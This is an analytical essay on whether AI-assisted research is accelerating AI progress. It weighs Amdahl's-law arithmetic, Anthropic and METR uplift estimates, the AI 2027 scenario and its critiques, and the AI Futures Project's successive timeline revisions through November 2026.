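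DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains in an interview published on November 29 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI helps people design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

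Both statements could be true. AI could be a major factor in recent gains without making progress any faster than before, if it is supplying much of the growth in research effort that steady progress requires. Something may also have changed in November, but more frequent model releases are weak evidence of that, because a company can divide the same progress among more releases.

### Why more code is not proportionally more research

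Writing code is only part of research. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times faster,

1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6.

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 1.7 times. Once coding is ten times faster, it takes up just 6% of the remaining time, so better coding tools would hardly help. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

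We can check the fourfold figure with the same formula. If AI speeds up parts of a job tenfold, those parts must make up 83% of the job for the worker to become four times as productive. Writing code alone is unlikely to make up that much of a researcher's work, so the staff's estimate can be right only if AI also does much of the debugging, testing and analysis. There is some evidence that it does. When a software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

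A fourfold gain for each person would still have a much smaller effect on AI progress, because experiments also need chips. Suppose, as in one of the economic estimates above, that labour has a third of the weight in research and compute has two thirds. Making labour four times as productive then raises the total research input by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If algorithmic progress speeds up by the same factor, we can calculate the effect on effective compute. With training compute growing 4.8-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, efficiency provides 41% of the growth on a log scale. Overall progress would therefore be faster by a factor of

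0.59 + 0.41 × 1.6 ≈ 1.25.

This is much less than METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. To double overall progress without faster growth in training compute, algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.4 times as fast. With a one-third weight on labour, researchers would need to be 40 times as productive, far more than the median researcher at Anthropic claimed in March. If a shortage of chips didn't limit research at all, they would need to be only 3.4 times as productive, which is close to what the staff reported.

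The poll fits METR's estimate fairly well if chips are a minor constraint, but poorly if they are a major one. The models also improved between March and October, and AI agents may do useful research that staff don't count as part of their own output. Part of the acceleration could also have another cause.

### Ideas and judgment

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty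 of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts to overcome. The company researchers had seen the technology's progress more closely, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. The sample was also not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

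Interviewees also proposed some milestones that we can check. One company researcher suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which might take "another five doublings". At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken almost three years, but AI could do roughly a working week's worth of software work after about 15 months. Another participant suggested watching for a tenfold uplift to AI researchers. The median uplift at Anthropic in March was less than half of that, even by the staff's own estimate. AI therefore seems to have become good at long coding tasks faster than it has sped up research.

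Anthropic has tried to measure AI models' research judgment directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

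These were moments when the person was already known to have done badly. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the AI would have the better idea about 42% of the time. A researcher could still gain a lot from those suggestions, but only by recognising which ones to follow.

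Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much. It says great ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this work. But Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that two inventions and their growing advantage at scale accounted for most of the measured gain in training efficiency up to 2023. If that pattern holds, AI could do nearly all the routine work and people would still have to find the ideas that matter most. Other evidence on AI's research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that rated AI's ideas highly compared with those of human researchers, and another that found AI weak at both choosing research and carrying it out.

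### Has AI progress accelerated?

If AI were making research much faster, AI itself should be improving faster, and by several measures it is. Anthropic reports that time horizons now double about every four months, down from every seven, so they are growing 1.75 times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did before.

The timing of the acceleration makes AI assistance an unlikely cause. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code, and the trial in early 2025 found that AI tools were still slowing down experienced developers. People invented reasoning models, so if these models explain the acceleration, forecasters who missed it underestimated human ingenuity rather than the research feedback loop.

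The gain from reasoning was also large. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training is worth about ten times as much training compute. That would add roughly 15 points to the index, based on the relationship between compute and the index in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. By comparison, the top score rose by only 12 points between January and September 2026. A single improvement of this size would look like a faster trend if its effect were spread over a year or two as developers learned to use it.

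Anthropic's own examples fit this explanation. Anthropic gives a time horizon of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. If AI assistance had caused the acceleration, we would expect faster doubling in the second year, when Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI. Three models from one company are too few to be conclusive, especially since the 12-hour estimate is so uncertain.

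The speedup from a one-off improvement should eventually fade, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep accelerating progress. Neither has clearly happened so far. METR's November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months is only about 11% faster than one every four months, and METR had changed its tasks. The measured trend would look much the same whether developers kept finding better ways to train reasoning models or AI assistance began to contribute as the first gains ran out.

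### What AI's proofs show

The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence that AI can have new ideas. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and colleagues' example of a problem that needs insight, followed in November. We can no longer reasonably assume that AI can help only with steady work.

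People had already stated both problems exactly, and a computer can check whether a proof is right. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that Lean's community certified it the day after its release. On such problems, an AI system can make thousands of bad attempts at little cost, because the checker rejects them. But if one in a thousand ideas for training AI were good, and testing each properly cost $100,000 in computing, finding the good one by trial and error would cost about $100 million.

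Researchers can often test ideas on small models, but the results don't always hold for large ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the open AI safety problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

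Some parts of AI research are almost as easy to check as a proof. In one test, models try to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Anthropic's best result rose from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs won't become 52 times faster.

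Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems of this kind, and less with designing new kinds of model, which are expensive to test. Progress could therefore speed up and then stall. For example, suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI makes the one that is easier to test ten times as efficient. The run then needs 45% less compute. Further improvements to that process could save at most another 5% of the original compute, so any gain beyond that would have to come from the other process.

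## Forecasts that counted on AI-assisted research, and how they have fared

If most forecasters give the research feedback loop too little weight, those who give it a lot of weight should make more accurate forecasts. Davidson's 2023 model included the loop, but the best-known forecast to rely on it is AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published this detailed scenario in April 2025. As the nonprofit's *Our first project* summarises it, AI automates all coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows late that year.

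When AI 2027 was published, the date in its title was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says the timeline resembled lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and other team members had later ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Events could therefore run somewhat slower than the scenario without showing that its authors expected progress to be too fast.

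### A century of research in ten months

The scenario passes through four milestones. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the best human researcher's whole job, also much faster and more cheaply. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any person at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

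For each step after the first milestone, the authors estimated how long people would need without AI tools or extra compute. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* collects their median figures, which appear below in the first two columns of numbers. The last column assumes that the speed-up rises smoothly from m₁ to m₂ during each step, so that

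time with AI = time without AI × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

| Step | Time without AI | Speed-up, start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

AI thus compresses 117 years of research into about ten months, which fits the scenario's course through 2027. If every speed-up were half as large, the same research would take about 19 months, but if the speed-up stayed at fivefold, it would take 23 years. Large errors in the multipliers need not invalidate the forecast, as long as the multipliers keep rising.

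Before the superhuman coder, the loop has much less effect. The authors put the speed-up at between 1.03 and 1.3 in early 2025.

### The slowest step

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that AI research involves too many different activities to be sped up so much. Researchers also collect data, design tests and manage training runs. If AI can't help with 1% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 100-fold. A 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if the unassisted part is below 0.05% of the work.

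Faster research tasks have a mild historical precedent. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts a researcher's remark that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, partly because people share code. Those tasks became hundreds of times faster, but Wiblin thinks this only kept the field's progress roughly constant.

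One commenter on the essay replied that the milestones already account for the objection. A superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better than the best people at the job, so no essential step would still need a person. If its copies also work 30 times as fast, they speed up even the hardest step by that factor. The essayist largely accepted this and agreed that they still disagreed mostly about how long it takes to reach the milestones. If AI stays bad at choosing experiments, for example, closing the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher could take far more than 3.4 years of human work.

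Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario's answer to the remaining problem, the shortage of chips, which is that smarter researchers get more out of the same compute. Algorithmic progress has supplied about half of recent gains, so making it ten times as fast would make overall progress about five times as fast even if compute stopped growing. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that researchers can speed up algorithmic progress tenfold without many more experiments, and economists have been unable to settle whether they can.

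### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model that the authors used to date the superhuman coder. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizon. It gave 45% weight to a case in which each doubling of the horizon was 10% easier than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, then ignoring any change in the pace of research, infinitely many take

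5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

titotal pointed out that today's horizon doesn't appear in this sum. An AI that could manage only tasks lasting nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could manage tasks of 15 minutes. The authors answered that a much weaker AI should also start with slower doublings, so nobody should change the starting horizon alone.

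They also defended the accelerating curve. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. This is a decent argument that growth must speed up eventually, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland guessed, from his own experience of programming, that the effect would become substantial for tasks of weeks to months. titotal also showed that many different curves fit the past data, and the forecasters agreed.

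The most relevant error for this question concerned AI's help with research. The model started with a speed-up of about 1.1 and, with Lifland's inputs, ended with 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Halfway there, it used the geometric mean of the two, which is 3.06. But a speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so Lifland had intended to average only the gains above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The code therefore far overestimated how much AI speeds up research at intermediate levels of ability. When run backwards in time, it even implied that earlier AI had slowed research down. Fixing this error alone moved the median forecast to a date nine months later.

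After further corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median from this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500, but maintained that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland's personal median was already later, at 2030, because he had allowed for mistakes that nobody had found yet.

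### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of events with each of the scenario's measurable predictions. Overall, events had moved at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. Most descriptive predictions, such as coding agents that were impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

The figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, which suggests the compute predictions held up better than the rest.

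We convert a pace into a date by dividing the forecast time by the pace. AI 2027 put the start of the rapid acceleration about 21 months after publication and the end about 32 months after. At 65% of the forecast pace, these become 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

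They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%. The change came partly from new data, but the team had also dropped some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks.

Uplift was much further behind, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of the scenario. Such a correction can make progress look slower than it was. Suppose someone forecasts that uplift will rise steadily from 1.2 to 1.4 over a year, and it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.25. The gain matches the forecast, but uplift ends the year only a quarter of the way along the forecast path. The forecaster's error was to overestimate how much AI was already helping researchers at the start.

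The overall grade is weak evidence about the feedback loop, because AI played only a small role in research in the scenario's version of 2025. If AI speeds up research by 10%, leaving out that speedup would change a year's progress by only about a month. The grade mainly shows that the scenario's forecasts of progress from ordinary trends were somewhat too high.

### The revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

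In December 2025 the team released the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Some journalists treated the new forecasts as a dramatic retreat from AI 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied that their views had moved gradually. They also changed the default inputs on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, which give earlier dates.

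| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April move. METR had released an improved set of tasks and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code was also earning money at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release.

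Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the shorter horizon takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which shortens his forecast by roughly six months at his new rate. His total revision was about a year and a half, so perhaps a third of it came from lowering the requirement, and most of the rest from evidence that AI was improving faster.

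### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to date it in August. Their favourite starts with coding uplift, and in its simplest form assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Then

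months needed = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21,

which gives May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The inputs that describe the present matter more:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

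An uplift of 1.2 is near the top of the range that METR's late-2025 trial supported, and Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in 2026. The method thus shifts the argument from the finish line to the starting point, which researchers can at least try to measure.

The evidence for the doubling time is weaker than it looks. Surveys of Anthropic staff gave an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another, seven months later. The gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model for its date. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the rise may come from comparing different people.

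The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team extended this trend and guessed what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than in April. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, but the agreement justifies only a little, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and admitted they might have been subconsciously steering towards their existing views. The team also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so comparisons with them are rough.

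### The autumn revision

The team changed its forecast much more sharply on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It was responding to METR's October estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. The team calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches dividing the doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, it had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

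Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. He had also given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now everyone on the team expected one in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

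If the estimate is right, it is the best evidence so far that forecasters underrate AI-assisted research, because it surprised people who had built their model around such research. But METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. METR also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it.

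Anthropic's own statements support the same conclusion. Cotra reports that Anthropic warned, in its filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence but thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

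The team's new dates come from several calculations. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, while extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. The team also kept only those runs of its existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date in those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. This filtering assumes that the model is sound and that the world is following one of its unlikely paths. But the model gave what happened a probability of under 4%, so it may well be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why it had missed.

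Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were updating too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that faster growth in experimental compute probably explains part of the acceleration. METR had found that training compute was not a big part of it, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. To the extent that this happened, spending caused the acceleration, not AI labour. If AI were responsible for 40% of a doubling instead of 80%, it would contribute a factor of 1.3.

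Tadepalli's other objection is that even after AI research is automated, superintelligence may need data from fields outside AI, which companies can't collect just by having better AI researchers. METR studied only AI research, so its results shouldn't change the minds of people who expect progress to stall for lack of that data.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Other experts' timelines also lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026. At the start of 2025, companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which was a reasonable argument for expecting very fast progress. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this might bring a time horizon of eight hours by August, but it didn't, as ryan_greenblatt (2025) notes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up by about half,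 which still disappointed anyone who had expected a jump.

By October, as Wiblin describes, AI agents seemed too unreliable to use, and many people regarded GPT-5 as a flop even though it was in line with the trend. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and expected good ones to take a decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he felt they were transforming his profession. Claude Opus 4.5 was reliable enough to finish substantial projects alone, although nobody had solved the problems, such as continual learning, that pessimists had called obstacles.

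Wiblin's own timeline shortened by about a year in the first half of 2026. Besides the agents, he cites rapid revenue growth and Anthropic's reports of faster research. He had also believed that AI was improving largely by using more compute on each answer, which would have made it increasingly expensive. But a later analysis found that its cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge. However, AI was still poor at messy work. One AI system opened a café in Stockholm and hired staff, but reduced the café's bank balance from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

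Opinion swung much more than measured ability did. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at the same fast rate in the autumn, when the mood was gloomy, and in the winter, when it was excited. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's version of the index then rose by about six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months progress returned to the earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thinks the jump came from training a much larger model. Anyone who revised their timeline on the jump alone probably mistook the effect of a larger model for a feedback loop from AI-assisted research.

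From 2022 until January 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. It moved to 2028 in February and to the end of 2029 by August. In 2026 his forecasts moved earlier again, and by November they were close to where they had started, although the milestones had changed along the way. Someone who looked only at the 2025 revisions could have concluded that people who count on the feedback loop habitually expect too much, but the 2026 revisions alone could have led to the opposite conclusion.

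A lasting bias should produce revisions that mostly go in one direction. Forecasters who expect to raise a probability next year should raise it now. Lifland's earlier record looks like this kind of bias. In 2022 his median forecast for AGI was around 2060, and in 2025 it was around 2031. He attributes the change partly to having repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores and real-world effects. His revisions since then have gone both ways, as we would expect if he had corrected the bias or were reacting to noise.

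The size of the swings can help distinguish between those two explanations. If a forecaster weighs evidence correctly, the squared changes in a probability that starts at p should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), however often it changes. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the limit is 0.25. Falling to 30% and returning to 50% adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, so one round trip is unremarkable, but four would total 0.32 and suggest overreaction.

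Many experts changed their forecasts together, but that also adds little because their evidence overlapped. METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures team's November revision. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, many of the autumn's forecasts will probably move later again at the same time.
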